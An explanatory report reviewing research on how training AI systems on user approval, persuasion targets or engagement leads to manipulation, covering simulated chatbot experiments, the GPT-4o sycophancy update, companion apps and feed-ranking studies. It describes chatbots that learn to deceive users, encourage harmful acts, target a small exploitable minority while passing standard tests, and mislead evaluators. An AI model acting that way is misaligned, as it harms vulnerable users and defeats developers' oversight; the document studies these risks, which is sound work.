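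Companies value users' own ratings because they are free, arrive continuously and reflect what keeps customers happy. They are also easier to game than paid raters' ratings. A chatbot usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal what the person giving the rating is like.

### Four simulated settings

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to make replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single ratings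 and doesn't require comparisons between two replies. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped improving.

Another copy of Llama simulated the ratings in three of the four settings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did so in the fourth, which involved advice about a risky action. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
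|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with tips on how to do it |
| Help with a booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed, which they could not see | To say the booking had succeeded, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if it had not tried to book |
| Advice on a risky action | The conversation after a pleasant first try at something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge them toward trying it |
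| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Even with such users, training might not have produced this outcome, because the model behaved acceptably at the start in nearly every case and the training method could discover new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

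The four settings support the manipulation argument in different ways. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly learned what users already rewarded. In the booking setting, it gave users a false belief. The advice setting is most like a feed that shifts its readers' tastes, because the chatbot changed what users did, and their experience then affected how they rated the rest of the conversation. None of the settings involved a lasting change in users' values. Williams and colleagues would call such a change "feedback tampering". They chose "gaming" instead because their chatbots mainly exploited flaws in how people give ratings.

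### Targeting 2% of users

Many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a difficult truth than get support for a habit they know is harmful. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some were exploitable and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Each user's description contained hints that made exploitable users seem gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others seem independent.

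Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when descriptions of these users did not present them as gullible, so it did not need signs of weakness to identify them.

An invented example shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose exploitable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of sound advice 70% of the time. If 2% of users are exploitable, the average approval rates are:

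| What the chatbot does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 70.4% |

The majority's ratings protect exploitable users only if the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, because encouraging everyone would sharply lower its score. A chatbot that can tell users apart could encourage only the exploitable ones. The developer would then see approval rise by 1.2 percentage points, and a reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about two harmful ones.

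### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety-training data into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

The second was to have another language model judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Such questions are harder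 for a filter to catch than lies, because a sincere assistant might ask them too.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed many of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline cases the filter let through.

The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users in training were exploitable, the scores did not differ at all. General test questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a developer has to examine conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot obtain. Adding safety data improved one chatbot's test scores, but it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

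Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often proposed deceiving users for their own good. This looks like intent, in the sense of planning a reply around its effect on the user. But a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

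### Limits of the simulation

The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and designed the ratings to reward it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits users who reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show how many such users exist or how they behave.

The experiment also does not confirm that longer horizons increase harmful behaviour. Training over as many as ten steps did not produce significantly more of it than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, which is plausible but leaves the prediction untested for chatbots.

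Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do seriously harmful things happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise user feedback. Since most companies disclose little about their training, this is a reason to investigate those platforms rather than evidence that such training caused the harm.

### Human evaluators and wrong answers

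Wen and colleagues used real people, but as evaluators rather than ordinary users. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, although its accuracy barely improved. They also approved wrong output more often:

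| Task | Wrong output approved before RLHF | Wrong output approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The other model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the few tests that evaluators devised, even though they failed more thorough ones. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, wrong output misled people far less often.

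Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the stories, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

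Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a general reward model, the full stories, a newer language model and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the short stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's team told them it had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full stories either. Chandna's team replies that those judges had other aids.

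The original study still shows that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after it is trained. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this, because both the model and its reward model lacked the information needed to work out the right answer. The corrected result also fits the manipulation argument's comparison of how easily honest and manipulative behaviour earn reward, because answering correctly became a good way to earn reward once the model could work out the right answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already had this effect in products.

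### How people respond to sycophantic replies

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 11 language models and then studied its effects on people. On average, the models endorsed the actions of someone asking for advice 49% more often than people did. In one test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts in which the community had blamed the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

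In three experiments, 2,405 people received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about a personal conflict. In two experiments, they imagined themselves in a situation from the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts.

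Participants also preferred the replies that had these effects. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. These differences are modest, but they consistently favour agreement, and training on thousands of such ratings can pick them up.

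In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the results compare a chatbot that always supports people with one that always condemns them. This is an important weakness, because a balanced adviser might have earned better ratings than either. The researchers also measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised. Although some studies find that people trust a flatterer more, a 2024 randomised study by María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced trust in an assistant.

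People often do not recognise a chatbot's flattery, which may be one reason they reward it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and signs of a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery or thought it normal for a chatbot. A minority accepted or even preferred replies they had recognised as manipulative, because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining, so their ratings would still reward manipulation.

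### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, more recent data and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its second account, OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies.

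OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on live users, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well.

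The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it counted the same kinds of ratings as the new reward signal. If users give a thumbs-up to agreeable replies that do not deserve it, training rewards sycophancy and the test results then favour launching the sycophantic model.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

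OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional early testing phase and to give testers' impressions more weight. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with a case like Alice's, where the assistant kept her satisfied by abandoning the diet she had asked it to support.

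These accounts are unusually direct evidence that training on approval can worsen a widely used product. It is unclear from them how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no test of the same update without the new signal. They also do not show that the model changed what users wanted.

### Companion apps when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and companies that earn money from engagement have a reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines what such apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user. The model sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" after four replies from the companion. The researchers collected 200 responses to these farewells from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz.

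Two people then sorted the responses and identified six types of emotional manipulation. In some, the chatbot implied that the user was hurting it by leaving. In others, it pressed the user to answer questions, or ignored the farewell and carried on. These tactics are manipulative in the broader sense because they exploit guilt or politeness instead of offering a good reason to continue. They need not be covert, since a user can see that a companion is pleading with them to stay.

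Researchers cannot tell from the responses alone why the chatbots behave this way. A company might have trained its model to prolong conversations, so that pleading became more frequent because it kept users talking. Its staff might have written instructions for a clingy character, or the model might have imitated emotional farewells in fiction. Only in the first case would optimising for engagement have produced the manipulation by itself. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the companies' instructions and training records, or a comparison of the same model before and after training on engagement.

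### Measurements and developers' responses in 2026

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since worked to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. Google DeepMind also reported less sycophancy in Gemini 3. These results come from the developers' own tests, and Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can do well on general tests while still treating some users badly.

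Conversations with real users are therefore better evidence. In 2026, Anthropic studied conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and Simon Willison quoted the main results in May. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave only deserved praise and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

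These rates are not comparable with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because Cheng and colleagues chose cases in which the community had blamed the writer. Anthropic also used its own classifier to judge its own product. The differences between topics are still informative. Users often cannot independently check answers about relationships and spirituality, and they usually give the chatbot only one side of a quarrel.

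Personalisation may make the problem harder to solve. OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality in response to the GPT-4o episode, but it found that memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2026 that features which adapt an assistant to one person over repeated sessions can make it more likely to validate that person. Other researchers are trying to correct the reward. Also in 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia at Harvard analysed how RLHF amplifies raters' bias toward agreement, and derived a penalty for agreeing when the facts do not justify it.

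## Systems trained to persuade people toward a set outcome

A chatbot trained on approval changes people's beliefs only when doing so pleases them. Developers can also train a system to change a belief or choice directly, for example by rewarding it whenever someone moves toward supporting a policy. Helping people then raises the system's score only if it moves them toward the set outcome. The system might succeed by presenting good evidence, exploiting people's weaknesses, or saying false things.

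### Learning to steer simple choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built systems that learn to steer people's choices in simple computer tasks. Because training directly on people would have taken far too many trials, they first trained a neural network on records of people doing each task normally, to predict their next choice. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, called the adversary, to steer this simulated person. They tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

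In the first task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice produced a smiley face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its objective was to make people choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not favour the target by giving it more rewards. The simulated person was based on data from 484 people. When the adversary played against 157 new participants, they chose the target 70% of the time.

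In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, and the adversary placed a reward on the other square on that turn. These tactics depended on a good model of the person. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the simulated human to the target only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the one trained on human data.

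The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and to do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared but not how many there were, and it received no information about the individual participant. The 139 participants who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third was a ten-round investment game. Each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 participants than an adversary that repaid at random. The same method can also serve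 a fair objective instead of an exploitative one. Another adversary, trained to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between the players. For example, if someone invested 10 units, it received 30 and returned about 10, which left each player with about 20.

These experiments meet the report's broader definition of manipulation more clearly than most recommender studies, because the first adversary succeeded by exploiting how people learn from incomplete experience. But the researchers had fixed the rewards in that task, so the adversary could not steer people by making the target better. The result therefore does not show that a system would choose exploitation if it had that option. The stakes were also tiny, and the adversary changed which square people clicked on, not their beliefs or values.

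### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the model's position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

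In one part of the study, the researchers optimised a chatbot's replies directly for belief change. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. The table compares this method with other ways of making a chatbot more persuasive.

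| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training the underlying model with ten times the computation | 1.6 |
| Giving it information about the person | 0.4 |

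This selection method increased the shift produced by a small, downloadable Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations had no significant effect. Personalisation did little, even when the system was given the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it, and details such as age and party. This counts against the idea that persuasive systems work mainly by exploiting each person's particular weaknesses, at least within one conversation. Personalisation should matter more when opposite approaches work on different people, as with the exploitable minority in the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues.

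The most effective of the eight strategies was telling the chatbot to use facts, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than that basic instruction. One was appealing to the listener's moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing experiences. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion.

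The extra claims were less reliable. An automated check, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies by predicted belief change lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

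In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive chatbots therefore made about three times as many accurate claims per conversation as the study average, and about seven times as many inaccurate ones.

Hackenburg's team found some evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product of persuasion and not its cause. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. False claims can still do as much damage when they are a by-product as when they are deliberate lies. Accuracy was not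 part of the objective, so it could fall whenever a less accurate reply was more persuasive, just as attributes left out of the objective can fall in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

More recent models can out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The first three concerned British policy issues. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to argue with information but had no extra training for persuasion. The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000, except for the first group in the table, whose top performers received £10. The shifts in the table are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

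| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |

The AI systems beat every group, including the coached debaters. Their lead over the uncoached groups ranged from 4.6 points against the debaters to 8.2 points against the ordinary workers. Coaching narrowed the gap by letting the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

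The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing faster and at greater length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

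Most of the change in attitudes had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less if the objective is a single act, because the change only has to last until the person donates or votes. A system that needs lasting support would have to keep talking to people, and the researchers don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations would build on each other. Participants were also paid to talk to strangers, which many people would avoid or cut short in everyday life.

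### Training on simulated customers, voters and readers

Most developers don't have tens of thousands of real conversations to train on, but they can simulate an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages about a product, a political candidate or a news story. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and chose between them. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the message most of them preferred, and the second also taught it to predict their comments.

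El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and problem checked | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
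| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased. El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that models compete more successfully but behave worse. It appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone. In another, a trained model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

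The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Most of the other increases were much smaller. Llama's rise in misrepresentation is especially uncertain because GPT-4o graded the sales pitches three times and twice found the same rate before and after training.

Falsehoods also can't explain most of the gains. Qwen's share of false posts rose by about 3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra posts had turned an even contest into a certain win, they would have added only about 1.6 points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5. Unless the checks missed many false posts, most of the gain came from other changes in Qwen's posts, and the extra falsehoods were a by-product, similar to the one Hackenburg's team found in real conversations.

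Real people might not reward the same messages as simulated audiences. El and Zou tested this for Llama's product descriptions, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. That is close to the simulated result, but people only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and the test did not track actual purchases. They did not run a human test for elections or social media.

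The simulated audience also saw only the messages. It could not check them against another source, return a faulty product, read a rival's correction or stop trusting a seller who had misled it. Real people can do these things, which El and Zou suggest might reduce the problem. Some results also did not hold when the researchers replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still rose, but on average election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

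### Manipulative tactics and their effects

Counting falsehoods misses other forms of manipulation, such as making people feel guilty or creating false urgency. Akbulut and colleagues measured how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). Their studies covered public policy, investment and health supplements in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

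In each study, one group talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a version that had the same kind of goal but was not given those instructions and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to buy a supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were not real.

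In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. So a model can use manipulative tactics to pursue a set outcome without being told to. But the researchers did not report a rate for the same model with no goal, so it is unclear how much of the 8.8% the goal caused.

The effect of the extra manipulation depended on the topic. For public policy, both versions of the model outperformed the cards on several measures but did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already held, but not at reversing them or getting people to commit money. In the health task, it reversed more views than the other version. Results also differed between countries, most clearly between India and the other two, so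 a test in one country or on one topic may not predict results in others.

Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups or making people doubt their surroundings was associated with more. These are only correlations. The model may have turned to guilt with people it was already failing to persuade, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

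### Whether persuasion rewards honesty

These results support an objection to the argument about manipulation. If facts persuade people better than emotional pressure or fabrication, a system trained to persuade should learn to inform people rather than manipulate them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI system could durably reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar studies in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts.

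The objection is right that persuasion does not require deception, but persuasive claims can look factual without being true. In a 2026 paper, Costello and a larger group reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The experiments with expert persuaders help explain both results. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

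As a rough calculation, suppose each claim a listener accepts moves them by 0.3 points, in line with the 2025 estimate, and each false claim they catch moves them back 3 points through lost trust, which is an invented figure. A false claim then raises the system's expected score if the chance of being caught is below about 9%. If the system already has more true claims than it can fit into the conversation, it gains nothing by adding false ones. But if the conversation has room for 25 claims and only ten true ones support the target, the system can gain by inventing the other fifteen.

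Optimising for persuasion therefore tends to favour true claims when the evidence supports the target, listeners can check what they are told, and the system's score includes a penalty for being caught. A shop assistant that depends on repeat customers may meet all three conditions. False claims become more useful to the system when any of these conditions fails, for example when it needs only a single vote or purchase and can get it before anyone finds out.

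A developer can also add accuracy to the objective, but a fixed target still affects which truths people hear. A system rewarded for raising support for a policy has no incentive to mention the best evidence against it, and may mislead someone without making a false claim. Its target also stays the same if new evidence shows that the policy does harm, whereas an honest adviser would change their recommendation.

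## What field experiments show about engagement ranking

Russell claims that news feeds scored on clicks have already learned to make people more predictable, which goes further than saying that an AI system can persuade people when told to. A sceptic can accept that a capable planner would make people more predictable and still doubt that today's feeds do. Changing what someone enjoys is hard, any single item has a tiny effect compared with the noise in people's clicks, and a ranker can probably gain more by finding items that suit people's existing tastes. A feed can also make someone's next clicks easier to predict without changing their tastes. If it introduces a keen cook to a new cookery channel, the cook may watch the next ten videos because they already like cooking.

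Experiments on feeds can measure four outcomes: what people see, how much they use the product, what they believe or feel, and what they come to want. Russell's claim is about the last of these. To test it, researchers could randomly assign people to an engagement-ranked feed or some other feed for a long period, then offer both groups the same items, including some from sources new to everyone. If the groups chose differently, the ranking would have changed what people want, not just what it offered them. If the engagement-ranked group's choices were also easier to predict, its members would have become more predictable in Russell's sense.

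Even that would not show that the algorithm picked items because of their effect on people. A further test, based on Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of tampering, would be to retrain the algorithm in a setting where recommendations do not affect preferences and see whether it recommends different items. The main field experiments mostly measure what people see, how much they use a platform and what they think about politics, so they test only parts of Russell's claim.

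### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared them over three months with users who kept the ranked feed. The chronological group spent substantially less time on the platforms and did less there, so the ranking increased use.

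The chronological group also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation on policy issues, feelings about the opposing party (affective polarisation), political knowledge, or other key attitudes.

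According to a research summary in the Niskanen Center episode *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, political attitudes also stayed the same in other experiments from the same collaboration, in which users saw fewer posts from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few months of engagement ranking alone greatly changes the average user's political views. They are less informative about the effects of particular kinds of content, because switching to a chronological feed changed several things at once. Seeing fewer insults might have made people less hostile while seeing more untrustworthy content made them more hostile, and the experiment would measure only the net effect. Participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiment began, so if ranking had already changed them, three months without it might not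 have been enough to undo the change.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching people to and from the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter. They ran the experiment without the company's cooperation, which was possible because X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

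The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm on for people who hadn't been using it, and of turning it off for people who had. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
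| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift. Neither change affected party identification, affective polarisation or well-being. In a summary by the University of St.Gallen, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

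To see what the algorithm promoted, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 22% in the chronological feed, while news organisations wrote 11%, compared with 27%. The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, for Democrats as well as other users.

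Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm off had no effect because people keep following the accounts they found through it, and so continue to see much of the same material. Users who newly encountered the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds, which contain only accounts they follow, had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The same explanation could apply to the Meta experiment, which found no change in attitudes.

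The rival explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they concede that people who dislike having an algorithm choose for them may also react differently when one does. An experiment would need to randomly assign new users to a feed when they join to rule this out.

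New follows are also the closest this experiment comes to measuring what people want, because users chose the accounts themselves and the choice affected what they saw outside the algorithmic feed. But the experiment cannot show whether users developed a new taste for conservative activism or just discovered writers they would always have liked.

The results also cover only one platform at one time. X's owner could influence the algorithm, and X could have changed it during the study without telling anyone. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Still, the study is good evidence that a ranking algorithm in real use can change political opinions within weeks.

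### Moving hostile political posts up and down

Researchers can change how much people see of one kind of post instead of switching a whole algorithm on or off. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with posts expressing hostility toward the other party or contempt for democratic rules. A language model scored each political post on eight such features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of them, using a browser extension that reordered each participant's X feed in real time.

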